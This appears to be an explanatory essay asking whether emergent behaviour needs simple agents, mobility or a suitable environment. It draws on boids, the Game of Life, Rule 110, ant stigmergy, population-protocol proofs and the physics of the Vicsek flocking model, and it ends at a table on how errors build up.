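# Do Emergent Behaviours Need Simple Agents, Mobility or a Suitable Environment?

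## The claim that emergence needs simple agents, and the terms for testing it

Emergence occurs when interactions between a system's parts produce a pattern or ability that no single part has. A flock of birds turns together although no bird directs the turn. Ants build efficient networks of paths between their nest and food although no ant has a map. A traffic jam persists as cars leave at the front and others arrive at the back. Self-organisation is a related idea, in which order forms and maintains itself without a central controller or an outside plan. Biologists, physicists, computer scientists and economists use both words, and many treat them as synonyms.

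The units in familiar examples of emergence are small, mobile and seem simple, which can suggest that emergence needs units of that sort. Testing this idea means asking whether agents must be simple, whether they must be mobile, and whether they depend on a particular kind of environment. An agent is a unit that senses something, follows a rule and acts. It may be a cell, a robot, an animal, a person or a program. The environment is everything outside the agents that affects them, including walls, food, the energy supply and the traces that agents leave behind.

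### A flock without a leader

The standard simulated example came from computer animation, where scripting the path of every bird in a flock was tedious and prone to error. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave each simulated bird, or "boid", its own small program with three rules. A boid avoids collisions with nearby flockmates, tries to match their speed and heading, and tries to stay close to them. Each rule produces a request for acceleration. A boid can accelerate only so much, so it meets the requests in that order until it reaches its limit. A boid about to collide may therefore briefly ignore the pull of the flock. "Nearby" means inside a sphere around the boid, with closer flockmates counting for more.

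Boids that start near one another soon fly in roughly the same direction at roughly the same speed. The flock divides to pass an obstacle, and small flocks merge into larger ones. No boid leads, and none stores a description of the flock. Reynolds had little to measure success by except agreement with some statistics of real flocks and viewers' recognition of the animation as a flock.

### What the definitions demand of the parts

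The flock shows both emergence and self-organisation. The two usually occur together, which is why people confuse them. *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (De Wolf and Holvoet, 2005) distinguishes them. In its definitions, a system shows emergence when interactions between its parts give rise, over time, to coherent properties of the whole that are new relative to the parts. It shows self-organisation when it acquires and keeps a structure without outside control, adapting to change.

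Emergence and self-organisation can each occur without the other. The volume of a gas comes from attraction and repulsion between its particles, and no particle has that volume, so it counts as emergent. Yet a gas in a steady state does not become more ordered over time, so it is not self-organising. De Wolf and Holvoet describe a group of software agents that elects one member as controller and follows its plan. The group orders itself without outside help, but the order was already in the controller's plan, so it is not emergent. The same holds if every agent has a model of the result the group is meant to achieve.

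That last case implies a condition on the agents. De Wolf and Holvoet count a pattern as new only if no part holds an explicit representation of it. This limits what an agent may know about the outcome, but not how much it can remember or compute about anything else. The plainer definition at the start of this section allows even this knowledge, because an agent that knows what a flock looks like is still not a flock. The difference matters for people, who can usually describe the queue or market they belong to.

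In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau called a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the outside conditions and the rules that govern the parts, but only by simulation. Even a perfect calculator would have to work through the system's history step by step to predict the state, though it would do so faster.

Bedau's main example was the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, which runs on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives if two or three were. One five-cell starting pattern, the R pentomino, spreads outward and scatters debris across the grid. Bedau asked whether it would grow for ever, and the only known way to find out was to let it run. Other patterns, called gliders, travel diagonally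 across the grid, though the cells themselves don't move. Conway proved that an arrangement of such patterns can carry out any computation, so very simple, motionless parts can form very complicated systems.

Bedau's definition does not restrict the parts to that level. It describes a relation between rules and outcome, which a crowd of people could satisfy as well as a grid of cells. Berenstain replied in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that the need for simulation is not enough and that the large-scale states must also be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than a full list of the details captures them. A flock easily meets this condition, since one heading and one speed summarise much of what hundreds of boids are doing. Compressibility is also a property of the whole and does not limit how complicated the parts may be. *Why Emergence and Self-Organization are Conceptually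 Simple, Common and Natural* (2025) defines emergent properties as properties of a whole that do not reduce to those of its parts, which sets no such limit either. If emergence needs simple agents, the reason must lie outside these definitions.

### Where the advice to keep agents small came from

One source of the claim is software engineering. In the 1990s some designers began to build programs as populations of agents instead of single large systems, and a number of them gave each agent a human-like ability to reason about coordination. Parunak (1997), who worked on factory software, thought this a mistake. In *Go to the Ant*, Parunak drew seven design principles from ants, termites, wasps, flocks and wolf packs, and argued that since these animals coordinate without elaborate reasoning, software agents don't need it either. This argument denies that agents must be complex, but it doesn't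 show that they must be simple.

Among the seven principles is the advice to keep agents small, and Parunak meant small in mass, in time and in scope.

Small in mass means that each agent makes up a small fraction of the whole, as one termite does of a colony's mound, so the failure of one has little effect. Parunak wrote that this advice came "not from our theory of multi-agent systems" but from programmers' experience that the difficulty of building a system grows exponentially with its size. In a supporting calculation, one hundred agents with ten behaviours each require about 100 × 10 = 1,000 pieces of programming. If each agent can be in any one of its ten behaviours, the population has 10¹⁰⁰ possible joint states, more than there are elementary particles in the universe.

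For a fixed amount of programming, the calculation does favour simple agents. Ten agents with a hundred behaviours each also take 1,000 pieces of programming, and they have only 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states. But the number of joint states includes everything a population could do, and most of those combinations are disordered. It has no bearing on whether the agents will settle into a pattern. The argument from programming effort is also weaker when all the agents run the same program, as boids do, because the programmer writes the richer program once and copies it.

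An agent that is small in time forgets. Pheromones, the scent markers that many insects lay, evaporate, so the trail to an exhausted food source disappears and ants stop following it. Parunak had built something similar into CASCADE, a conveyor system in which each segment is an agent. The chance that a segment passes surplus parts to a neighbour rises when that neighbour requests a part and falls when the segment sends one, so old information fades without a separate step to delete it. The ants' forgetting happens in the environment, so an ant with an excellent memory could use the same evaporating trail and the colony could still discard outdated information.

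An agent that is small in scope senses and acts only nearby, and Parunak cited experiments to support limiting agents in this way. The biologist Stuart Kauffman had simulated random networks of on-off elements with around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. When each element took input from no more than three or four others, a network could settle within about 100 steps into a cycle only 10 to 20 steps long. Densely connected networks did not settle easily. In a predator-prey simulation by Takashina and Watanabe, agents did better with longer-range sensors up to a point, then worse. Parunak saw a similar effect in simulated ants, which sorted their nest badly when they remembered too much.

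The predator-prey result held for a fixed sensor bandwidth. Parunak's explanation was that an agent's picture of its surroundings loses accuracy once its sensors cover more than its inputs can represent. A shorter reach fixes this, but on the same explanation a richer input might too, and that would make the agent more capable. The finding concerns a mismatch between reach and input capacity, and it leaves open what would happen if both grew.

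Parunak's animal evidence came from programs that reproduced a colony's behaviour. Parunak called this method "suggestive rather than conclusive", because other rules might produce the same result and because likeness to a real colony is a subjective judgement. Parunak also accepted that a central plan may outperform a population of agents in a stable environment, and that particular circumstances may justify exceptions to every principle. Vidal's lecture slide *Keep Agents Small* condenses the principle and includes "Ants are small but plentiful" and "Large programs are hard to write", but omits the exceptions.

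### Small, simple and incapable

Parunak's "small in mass" describes an agent relative to its system, so a professor of mathematics is small relative to a city. Simplicity concerns how much an individual agent can remember, sense, compute or plan. A capable agent may still follow a simple rule. As Green (2023) points out in *Emergence in complex networks of simple agents*, people are not simple agents, but simple rules often govern what they do in crowds and markets. An agent can also lack knowledge of the whole system without being stupid. In *Swarms can be rational*, Kaminka argues that swarm members can be rational even when they choose actions without knowing the effect on the group, sometimes to their own disadvantage.

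The literature on swarms, where the belief in simple agents is strongest, does not use the word in one sense either. Eric Bonabeau, Marco Dorigo and Guy Theraulaz wrote the book that popularised swarm intelligence in 1999. Martinoli (2001) quotes their definition in *Collective Complexity out of Individual Simplicity*. It covers "any attempt to design algorithms or distributed problem-solving devices" modelled on insect colonies and other animal societies. The definition names the source of inspiration but does not mention simple agents, although the approach itself stresses local interactions among relatively simple agents. Martinoli, a roboticist reviewing the book, objected that its insects are simpler than real ones, since bees and ants learn and remember.

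Other texts treat simplicity as more central. The encyclopedia article *Swarm intelligence* lists interaction through simple behavioural rules that use only local information as a typical property of swarm intelligence systems. *Swarm Robotics* (Şahin, 2005) defines its field as the study of how large numbers of "relatively simple" physical agents can produce a desired collective behaviour through local interactions.

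Şahin then explained that "relatively" meant the robots should be incapable or inefficient at the task at hand, so that either one robot would struggle to do it alone or a group would do it better or more reliably. An ant is incapable when its prey is too heavy for it to drag. The criterion does not limit the complexity of a robot's hardware or software, so a sophisticated robot meets it if the load is heavy enough. Being crude is not enough to meet it if the task is trivial and working in a group brings no benefit. Şahin also intended the criteria to measure the degree to which the term applies, and warned against using them as a checklist.

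Some later work returned to simplicity in the ordinary sense. *Phenotypic Plasticity Provides a Bioinspiration Framework for Minimal Field Swarm Robotics* (2020) names a "swarm principle" of individual simplicity and gives reasons not to build cleverer robots. Complex robots would do individually what is supposed to emerge from the swarm, engineers would find them harder to understand, and they would be too expensive to lose in dangerous places.

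Readers easily merge three claims from this literature.

- Simple agents suffice. Boids and the Game of Life support this directly, because a single working example establishes that something is possible.
- Simple agents work better. This is a comparison, and it needs evidence about more capable agents on the same task. Most of the reasons that engineers give (cost, ease of programming, tolerance of failures) belong here, and the answer can change when processors become cheap or the task changes.
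- Only simple agents count. This is a decision about words. If a field reserves the name "swarm" for simple units, every swarm will have simple units, and no experiment could turn out otherwise.

All three claims could be true even if emergence were common among highly capable agents. A further claim, that emergence never happens without simple agents, would rule this out, and people tend to infer it after hearing the other three in quick succession.

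### The work that an environment can do

Ant trails show why simple agents can get by with so little. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term stigmergy in 1959, in a study of termites, for coordination through traces that agents leave in the environment and later respond to. Parunak sets out a version with five rules per ant:

1. Avoid obstacles.
2. Wander at random, but lean towards any pheromone nearby.
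3. While carrying food, drop pheromone at a constant rate.
4. On finding food with nothing in hand, pick it up.
5. On reaching the nest with food, put it down.

Only ants carrying food lay scent, so every trail starts at a food source. When one of these ants gets home, its trail connects the food to the nest, and ants leaving the nest can follow it. They find the food, return and add more scent, which draws more ants. Random wandering produces short cuts across the bends, so the path straightens with use. While the food lasts, traffic can replace the scent that evaporates. When the food runs out, ants leave without any and lay no scent, so the trail fades. If it loses a tenth of its scent every minute, for example, half is gone in about seven minutes and about 4 per cent remains after half an hour.

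No ant remembers the route, compares two routes or learns that the food has gone. The scent on the ground stores the information, which is lost as the scent evaporates. Even a simple ant must be able to smell, recognise food and nest, and be in one of two states, loaded or empty. But the environment does much of what a planner would do in its head. Without the scent, the same ants would need better memories or some other way to communicate.

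In Parunak's account, evaporation also lets ants organise without violating the second law of thermodynamics, which holds that a closed system tends towards disorder. A population that becomes more orderly must therefore export disorder elsewhere, which Parunak called an "entropy leak". As the scent that ants lay evaporates, its molecules scatter, so disorder grows among the molecules while order grows in the ants' paths. This requires energy from outside. Parunak considered that energy necessary but "hardly sufficient", noting that petrol can fuel the machinery that puts up a building or a bomb that knocks one down.

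Parunak turned this into a design proposal for artificial agents. Something should flow among the agents or through their environment, the agents should be able to sense the flow and orient themselves to it, and their actions should reinforce it. In ant colonies the flow is scent, and in markets it is money, which draws in suppliers when buyers spend it. The physical part of the argument is secure for real agents, which stop when their energy runs out. But boids flock without fully following the design proposal. Reynolds gave them a limit on acceleration and a drag on speed, so the simulated flock does lose motion and settle down, but the boids respond to one another directly and leave no trail or currency for others to follow.

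"Environment" therefore covers several things, and the claim that emergence needs a suitable environment is too vague to test until someone says which they mean. Four parts of the environment recur in the literature.

- Space sets who meets whom. Parunak's ants find food only if it lies close enough to the nest for a wandering ant to reach it. Obstacles make a flock split, and Reynolds suspected that much of the complexity of real flocks might come from the complexity of their surroundings.
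- A source of energy keeps the agents going and pays for the order they build.
- A shared memory, such as a scent trail or a half-built termite column, carries information from one agent to another and from one time to the next.
- Scarcity or selection gives agents a reason to act together, or removes the ones that do not. Amoebae of the species *Dictyostelium discoideum* feed separately while food is plentiful. When it runs out, as Şahin recounts, the starving cells release pulses of a chemical that attracts their neighbours, and typically 10,000 to 100,000 of them gather into a single slug that can crawl away.

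An environment may supply some of these but not others. The Game of Life has only space, unless the computer's electricity is counted. Scarcity may also matter at only one stage of a process. For example, hunger makes the amoebae start gathering, and chemical signals then guide them.

### What a fair test looks like

A property is necessary for a pattern if the pattern never occurs without it. It is sufficient if the pattern always occurs when the property is present, other conditions being equal. It is helpful if the pattern occurs sooner, more often or more reliably with it. These relations need different evidence. For example, one clear flock of complicated agents would refute the claim that simplicity is necessary for flocking, but more flocks of simple agents would not support it, because they don't show whether flocks can form without simplicity.

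To test a supposed prerequisite, then, an experimenter removes it, holds the other factors fixed and checks whether the pattern still appears. Reynolds did something close to this by accident. In an earlier version of the program, each boid steered towards the centre of the entire flock, rather than the centre of its neighbours as in the later version. Scattered boids all converged on one point at once, which does not resemble flocking. Reynolds concluded that flocking "depends upon a limited, localized view of the world."

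The experiment is good, but the conclusion goes a little too far. Reynolds's software had the exact position and velocity of every object, and it discarded most of this information before applying the rules. The experiment changed which information the rules used, while the agents' capacity stayed the same. A pull towards a common centre failed, but that is only one way of using global information. A different rule might take in the whole flock and still give most weight to the neighbours. Reynolds thought that real birds do something similar, since long-range vision presumably lets distant flocks find each other and join.

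Holding the other factors fixed is difficult. Agents that move faster also meet more neighbours, so changing mobility also changes who interacts with whom unless the experimenter controls for it. Ants with better memories may gain little while a scent trail already stores the route, so a researcher who gave them memory without removing the trail could wrongly conclude that memory never matters. The researcher also needs to choose a measure of the pattern in advance, because viewers' judgements of what looks like a flock are weak evidence that two flocks are of the same kind, and weaker evidence that a scattered group is not a flock.

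If a pattern appears without the supposed prerequisite, then that pattern does not need it. If the pattern fails to appear, the result covers only the rules the researcher tried, and another rule might have worked. Showing that no rule would succeed for agents of a given capacity requires a proof that covers every rule they could follow.

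## What proofs show about units with little memory

A proof that covers every rule agents might follow needs an exact definition of an agent. Proofs usually define it as a unit with a fixed number of states that changes state by a fixed rule, so "simple" here means that the unit has very little memory.

### A moving pattern on cells that stay put

Bedau's example, the Game of Life, is a cellular automaton, which is a grid of identical cells that all update at once. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and its neighbours' states. A Life cell has one bit of memory, alive or dead. It will be alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive now, or if it is alive now and exactly two of them are.

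A glider has five live cells, marked # here:

```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

At the start, the top live cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three each have only one live neighbour, so both die. The dead cell at the left of the second row and the dead cell below the middle of the row of three each have three live neighbours, so both come alive. In each later step, two cells also die and two come alive. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right. Only one cell is alive both at the start and at step 4, and it is dead at step 3.

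The glider crosses the grid while every cell keeps its place and its eight neighbours. If we count the glider as the real agent, then a mobile agent has emerged from immobile ones. The cells did not need to move, but they needed a way for a change in one place to affect the next.

People build computers in Life by using gliders as signals. Myreen and Carneiro (2025) explain the method in *GOL in GOL in HOL*. The Gosper glider gun, a pattern that emits a glider every 30 steps, produces a regular stream in which a glider stands for 1 and a gap stands for 0. If two streams cross so that colliding gliders destroy each other, a glider in stream *a* gets through only where stream *b* has a gap, so what remains of *a* carries "*a* and not *b*". If *a* is an unbroken stream from a gun, the result is "not *b*". Two collisions in sequence give "*a* and *b*", and "and" and "not" are enough to build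 any logic circuit.

Myreen and Carneiro used a slightly larger travelling pattern for their signals and built a circuit that behaves like a single Life cell. The circuit measures 3,150 by 3,150 cells, so it takes nearly ten million one-bit units to simulate one. They used HOL4, a program that checks proofs, to confirm that a grid tiled with copies of this circuit runs the Game of Life correctly.

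A circuit of fixed size has fixed memory, but a general computer needs memory that can grow. The proof that Life can carry out any computation therefore uses gliders to build a machine with a fixed set of states connected to two counters, as *Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Persistent Patterns and Colliding Particles in the Game of Life* (2018) describes. Such a machine can compute anything that a computer with unlimited memory and time can, and computer scientists call a system with this ability universal.

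Rule 110, an even simpler automaton that runs on a single row of 0s and 1s, is also universal. A 0 becomes 1 if the value to its right is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if the values on both sides are 1, and all other values stay the same. Stephen Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that this rule was universal, and Cook (2004) proved it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*.

The proof translates a computer program, in several stages, into a starting row for Rule 110, and *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes the steps. The middle of the row encodes the data. A pattern that encodes the program repeats forever to the right, and another pattern repeats forever to the left and sends in gliders that help process the data. Each cell stores only one bit, but the starting row is infinite and someone has to design it with great care.

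Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) point out in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that this translation could carry out the computation by itself if the encoding were complicated enough. They checked Rule 110 and found that encoding the input and decoding the output take polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, so the cells do perform the computation.

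A universality proof shows what can happen from some starting arrangement, but not that such arrangements are common. Myreen and Carneiro note that a busy pattern drawn in a Life simulator quickly turns into a chaotic mess. Their own circuit is not self-organising in De Wolf and Holvoet's sense, because its designers supplied its order.

### Agents that meet by chance

Cells in a grid always have the same neighbours. In *Computation in Networks of Passively Mobile Finite-State Sensors*, Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues (2004) studied units whose neighbours change. They imagined a flock in which each bird carries a temperature sensor, and asked whether the sensors could together work out if at least five birds had a fever. Each sensor has a fixed amount of memory and no unique identifier, and can communicate only with a sensor that comes close. The sensors are passively mobile, meaning that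 they move with the birds and have no control over where the birds fly.

A population protocol is a set of rules for agents with little memory. The only assumption is that the meetings between agents are fair, meaning that every pair meets again and again, and any sequence of meetings that always remains possible eventually happens.

For example, sensors carried by birds can detect whether at least three of the birds have a fever. A sensor starts at level 1 if its bird has a fever and at level 0 if not. When two sensors at level 1 meet, one moves up to level 2 and the other stays. When two at level 2 meet, one moves up to level 3. Level 3 is an alarm, and any sensor that meets one at level 3 also moves to level 3.

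With three hot birds, the levels go from 1,1,1 to 1,1,2, then to 1,2,2, then to 1,2,3, and the alarm spreads. With two hot birds, the levels go from 1,1 to 1,2 and stop there, because no two sensors share a level above 0.

It is easy to prove that this always works. A sensor moves up from a level only when it leaves another behind, so a level, once occupied, never empties. When the first sensor reaches level 3, there must still be one at level 2 and one at level 1, so at least three birds are hot. Conversely, suppose that three or more birds are hot and there is no alarm yet. Their sensors are all at level 1 or 2, so at least two share a level. Fairness guarantees that such a pair eventually meets and one moves up. This cannot go on for ever without a sensor reaching level 3.

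Each sensor needs only four levels, or two bits of memory, regardless of the flock's size. No sensor holds the answer at the start, and none ever stores which birds are ill.

Angluin and colleagues also found a way to test for a percentage, even though the answer depends on the size of the flock, which a sensor with fixed memory cannot store. To test whether at least 5 per cent of the birds are hot, each sensor keeps a counter that runs from −19 to 19. Sensors on hot birds start at 19 and the rest at −1, so the total is zero or more exactly when at least one bird in twenty is hot. In a flock of 100 with five hot birds, the total is 5 × 19 − 95 = 0. When two sensors meet and the sum of their counters fits within the range, one takes the sum and the other drops out of the count. The sum of a positive and a negative counter always fits, so they keep cancelling until the remaining counters agree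 in sign. The sensors that dropped out copy the answer from those still counting.

The 2004 work left open the limits of such methods. Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues later proved, in *The Computational Power of Population Protocols*, that if every agent can meet every other and each has a fixed number of states, a population can answer exactly the semilinear questions.

A question about how many agents started with each input is semilinear if you can write it using addition, comparison and remainders after division by a fixed number, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Multiplying a count by a fixed number is allowed, since that is repeated addition. Semilinear questions include "Are there more hot birds than cold ones?", "Is the number of hot birds even?" and "Are between 15 and 20 per cent of the birds hot?" When there is only one count, a question is semilinear exactly when its yes and no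 answers repeat in a fixed cycle past some size, as the answers to "Is the number even?" do every two numbers. No population protocol can decide whether the number of hot birds is a power of two, because the gaps between powers of two keep growing and so the answers never settle into a cycle. Nor can any protocol decide whether the number of birds of kind *c* equals the number of kind *a* multiplied by the number of kind *b*.

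This result rules out every set of rules at once, which Reynolds's failed flock could not do. The proof relies on the agents' inability to detect whether there are others that have not yet interacted, so part of the population can always run as though it were the whole.

How agents communicate, as well as how much they remember, limits what they can compute. In a normal population protocol, both agents in a meeting can change state. A passive radio tag, by contrast, does not register that a reader has scanned it. Angluin and colleagues showed that agents that communicate this way can count only up to a fixed limit, so they cannot take a majority vote. If the information also arrives after a delay, they can detect only which inputs are present.

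The same work also covers agents with unlimited memory. Suppose that anonymous agents send one another messages of any length, and that the only guarantee is that a message sent infinitely often reaches everyone infinitely often. These agents too can detect only which inputs are present. Unlimited memory does not help them, because with only this guarantee they cannot tell many senders from one that repeats the same message.

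### What a little more memory adds

Chatzigiannakis, Michail and colleagues (2010), in *Passively Mobile Communicating Machines that Use Restricted Space*, replaced the fixed-state agents with tiny computers whose memory can grow with the population size, *n*. They worked out how fast that memory must grow before the group can do anything that fixed-state agents cannot.

If memory grows more slowly than log log *n*, where *n* is the number of agents, the group can still answer only semilinear questions, so the extra memory doesn't help. The base-two logarithm of *n* is roughly the number of digits needed to write *n* in binary. For a million agents, log *n* is about 20, and log log *n*, the logarithm of that, is a little over 4.

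Agents whose memory grows more slowly than log log *n*, where *n* is the population size, stop using the extra memory once the population is large enough. An agent gets a new memory content by meeting another agent, so if one group can produce the first agent's content and another group can produce the second's, the two groups together can produce the new one. The number of agents required therefore at most doubles with each new content. Two bits allow four contents, so 2⁴ = 16 agents are enough to produce any content that can occur. With three bits, 2⁸ = 256 are enough. Because memory grows so slowly, this number eventually falls below half of the population. Each half can then produce any content that can occur, so agents with any two of these contents can meet. Every meeting that could produce a new content in a larger population is therefore already possible in this one, and agents in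 larger populations never need another bit.

With memory proportional to log log *n*, the group can tell whether the number of hot birds is a power of two, which it cannot do with fixed memory. Every hot bird's sensor starts at level 1. When two sensors at the same level meet, one moves up a level and the other drops to 0. Eight sensors at level 1 become four at level 2, then two at level 3, then one at level 4. Six become three at level 2, then one at level 3 and one at level 2, which cannot combine because their levels differ. The number of hot birds is a power of two exactly when a single sensor remains above level 0, and a separate fixed-memory protocol can check for that. In a flock of a million, the levels go no higher than 20, which fits into five bits. A sixth bit is needed only at about two billion birds.

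The larger jump comes at memory proportional to log *n*, because an agent can then store a number as large as the population. Chatzigiannakis and colleagues numbered the agents using a rule much like the one in the fever example. All agents start at 0, and when two with the same number meet, one adds 1 to its own. Eventually each agent has a different number from 0 to *n* − 1, and the agents can learn the size of the population from the highest. They then work as a single computer, with each agent holding a share of the memory. The agent running the program passes control to the agent with the next or previous number when they meet. If an agent changes its number or learns of a larger population, it erases its work and starts again.

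The theorem covers questions whose answer does not depend on which agent has which input. A population whose agents each have memory proportional to log *n* can answer exactly those such questions that one nondeterministic computer could answer with memory proportional to *n* log *n*. A nondeterministic computer may guess, and it answers "yes" if some series of guesses leads to "yes". In the population, the guesses come from the unpredictable order in which agents meet. For a million agents, the memory is 20 bits each, less than three letters of text take up, and about 20 million bits in total. The population can then easily multiply two counts.

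*The Expressive Power of Uniform Population Protocols with Logarithmic Space* (Czerner, Fischer and Guttenberg, 2024) covers the range between the two thresholds. It measures memory by the number of states an agent can have, so log *n* states amount to only about log log *n* bits. With that little memory per agent, the population has the same computing power as a nondeterministic computer with memory proportional to (log *n*)², or about 400 bits for a million agents.

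In all these models, an agent with more memory can follow the rules of an agent with less and leave the rest of its memory unused, so extra memory never removes an ability from the group. Proofs about what a group can compute might therefore show that simple agents are enough for a task, or that they fail at it, but they could not show that a task requires simple agents. Any argument for that has to rest on how capable agents actually behave.

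### Fixed neighbours and free mixing

Agents with fixed memory can compute more in a network where each communicates only with the same few neighbours than in a flock where everyone eventually meets everyone. *Stably computable properties of network graphs* (Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, 2005) shows that identical sensing devices in a network of unknown size and layout can detect whether every device has at most a given number of neighbours. If so, they can organise themselves into a computer whose memory is proportional to the size of the network, which is the most possible up to a constant factor.

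A group of agents with little memory can store far more information in a fixed network than when the agents mix freely. Suppose a million agents have four states each. If they mix freely, agents in the same state are interchangeable, so the only lasting information in the group is how many agents are in each state. Those four counts take about 80 bits. In a fixed network, it also matters which agent is in which state. A row of a million agents can hold a million-bit message because each agent's place in the row marks which bit it holds, an order that mixing would destroy.

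Immobile agents can also imitate freely mixing ones. Angluin and colleagues had already shown that any connected network can simulate a population in which everyone meets everyone, so no connected network has less computing power than a freely mixing population. One method is for neighbours to swap states, so that the states wander through the network while the agents stay still, just as the glider moves across fixed cells.

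The advantage of a fixed network over free mixing depends on each agent having few neighbours and on agents being too simple to carry an identifying number. A fixed network that links every agent to every other gives no more power than free mixing, since nothing distinguishes one place from another. The numbered agents of Chatzigiannakis and colleagues mix freely and still pool all their memory, because their numbers distinguish them as places in a network would.

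Storage outside the agents can do that job too. Chatzigiannakis and colleagues describe a variant in which agents have fixed memory and mix freely, but every pair shares a small mark that both can read and change when they meet. A group of *n* agents then has the power of a nondeterministic computer with memory proportional to *n*², which is more than agents with 20 bits each achieve. The marks resemble the ants' scent trail, except that they are attached to pairs of agents instead of places. Real birds seem to have nowhere to keep half a trillion such marks, but in the model the gain comes entirely from the surroundings.

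### Speed, usefulness, bodies and noise

A population protocol guarantees only that the sensors will eventually give the right answer. In the two-bird example they give it from the start, but no sensor can ever rule out a third hot bird. Angluin and colleagues wrote in 2004 that "eventually" was "probably not a strong enough guarantee for most practical situations".

The results about speed need an added assumption, which is that pairs of sensors meet at random. The protocol for deciding whether a number is odd or even merges the sensors' tallies until one sensor holds the result. That sensor must then meet each of the others. For 1,000 birds this takes nearly five million meetings on average, or about 9,500 per bird. Protocols that start with a single leader are much faster, and so are some with more memory. *Efficient Stable Word-RAM Simulation by Population Protocols* (2026) presents protocols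 that use a growing number of states to compute quickly beyond the semilinear limit and still always reach the right answer.

Cotler and colleagues proved that a system able to carry out any computation may still be unable to support self-replication. They built a one-dimensional cellular automaton in which moving "heads" read and write symbols along the row, as in a simple computer. A single head can carry out any computation. But two heads stop when they come close to each other, and a head also stops when it reaches a cell that another head has marked. No information can pass between heads, and no active pattern in this automaton can produce an unlimited number of copies of itself. Patterns in the Game of Life can, because the Game of Life meets a stricter standard of universality, under which it can imitate every other two-dimensional automaton in full. For Rule 110 the question is open.

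These agents have no bodies, so they take up no room, cannot block one another's view and never run out of energy. The movement that brings every pair together uses no energy and never fails, which is a strong assumption about the environment. Computer scientists and engineers have also produced proofs about robots that gather in one place, and these do deal with bodies and sensors.

Noise does the most damage. Switching off the middle cell in the glider's row of three at the start leaves two live cells after one step and none after two. Population protocols are also fragile. Chatzigiannakis and colleagues cite a proof that they can tolerate only a fixed number of agents breaking down, however large the population, and not even one agent that behaves arbitrarily. A real flock keeps its direction even though every bird constantly makes small errors, and physicists who study that kind of agreement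 include noise in their models from the start.

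## What physics shows about movement and agreement on a direction

In *Why walking is easier than pointing*, Toner (2018) described a million people standing on a flat, featureless plain in fog, each able to see only a few neighbours. They all try to point in the same direction by copying their neighbours, each making small errors. People close together roughly agree, but the errors build up with distance, so people far apart point in very different directions. If the same people try to walk in the same direction instead, with the same fog and the same errors, they succeed.

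The thought experiment changes whether the agents move and keeps their intelligence, senses and accuracy the same, so it is a fairly clean test of mobility. Success means long-range order, agreement on a direction that survives however large the group becomes. Toner, a physicist lecturing in the Alps, joked that the venue was a bad place to try the experiment because Mont Blanc would give everyone something to point at. Agents that stand still and point fail to reach long-range order only where the environment offers no direction and each agent can't see most of the group.

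### The Vicsek model and the Mermin-Wagner theorem

The walkers follow a rule that the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues introduced in 1995. It resembles Reynolds's boids with only the matching of headings left in. In the version that Ginelli (2016), in *The Physics of the Vicsek Model*, sets out, every particle repeats four steps:

1. Find all the particles within a fixed distance, including itself.
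2. Treat their headings as arrows of equal length and take the direction of the average arrow.
3. Add a random error to that direction.
4. Move a fixed distance in the new direction.

The noise setting runs from 0, where copying is perfect, to 1, where every heading is random. The length of the group's average arrow measures agreement. It is 1 if all the headings are the same, and about 1/√*N* if *N* particles head in random directions, or 0.001 for a million particles. The particles begin to move together when the noise falls below a threshold that depends on their density and speed.

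At zero speed, the particles can only turn, like the arrows in the XY model, an older model that physicists use to study magnets. Each arrow stays at a fixed site and turns towards its neighbours' directions, with errors caused by heat. The Mermin-Wagner theorem of 1966 shows that any heat prevents long-range order in such a system if the arrows are arranged on a line or flat sheet, respond only to others nearby, and can point in any direction, with none favoured.

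The theorem also assumes thermal equilibrium, a state in which no energy flows through the system and every process is as likely to run backwards as forwards. Walkers are not in equilibrium, because they spend energy to keep moving against friction. Toner makes the same point about flocking birds. Ginelli adds that behaviour changes abruptly at zero speed, so even very slow particles behave in a fundamentally different way from stationary ones.

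A sheet of pointers can still have a weaker kind of agreement, called quasi-long-range order, which fades very slowly with distance. *The XY model with vision cone* (Bandini, Venturelli and colleagues, 2025) quotes a formula for the XY model in which the length of the average arrow is proportional to *N* raised to the power −*T*/8π*J*, where *N* is the number of pointers, *T* is the temperature and *J* is the strength of the pull between neighbours. If *T* is half of *J*, a thousandfold increase in the number of pointers shortens the average arrow by only about 13 per cent. At that level of noise, a crowd of a few thousand pointers would look well aligned, and the theorem would matter only for far larger crowds.

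### How errors build up among pointers

Toner derived the pointers' failure by tracking their errors. Suppose they stand on a square grid and each repeatedly adopts the average direction of the four nearest people. One person starts 40 degrees off and everyone else is aligned. After one step that person is back in line, but the four neighbours are each 10 degrees off. Each further step spreads the error among more people, but the total stays at 40 degrees.

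An error in direction spreads through the group like milk through unstirred coffee. The distance it covers grows as the square root of time, so spreading ten times as far takes a hundred times as long. Meanwhile, the agents keep making new errors, so the outcome depends on whether they can share errors as fast as they make them.

If we ignore constant factors, a pointing error takes a time of about *r*² to spread across a patch of people of radius *r*, and in that time each person makes about *r*² new errors. On a plane the patch holds about *r*² people, so together they make about *r*⁴ errors. Errors to the left and right mostly cancel, leaving a net error of typical size *r*², the square root of their number. Divided among *r*² people, that is about 1 each, whatever the size of the patch.

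| | On a line | On a plane | In three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the patch | *r* | *r*² | *r*³ |
| Errors they make | *r*³ | *r*⁴ | *r*⁵ |
| Typical sum of the errors | *r*√*r* | *r*² | *r*²√*r* |
| Share per person | √*r* | 1 | 1/√*r* |

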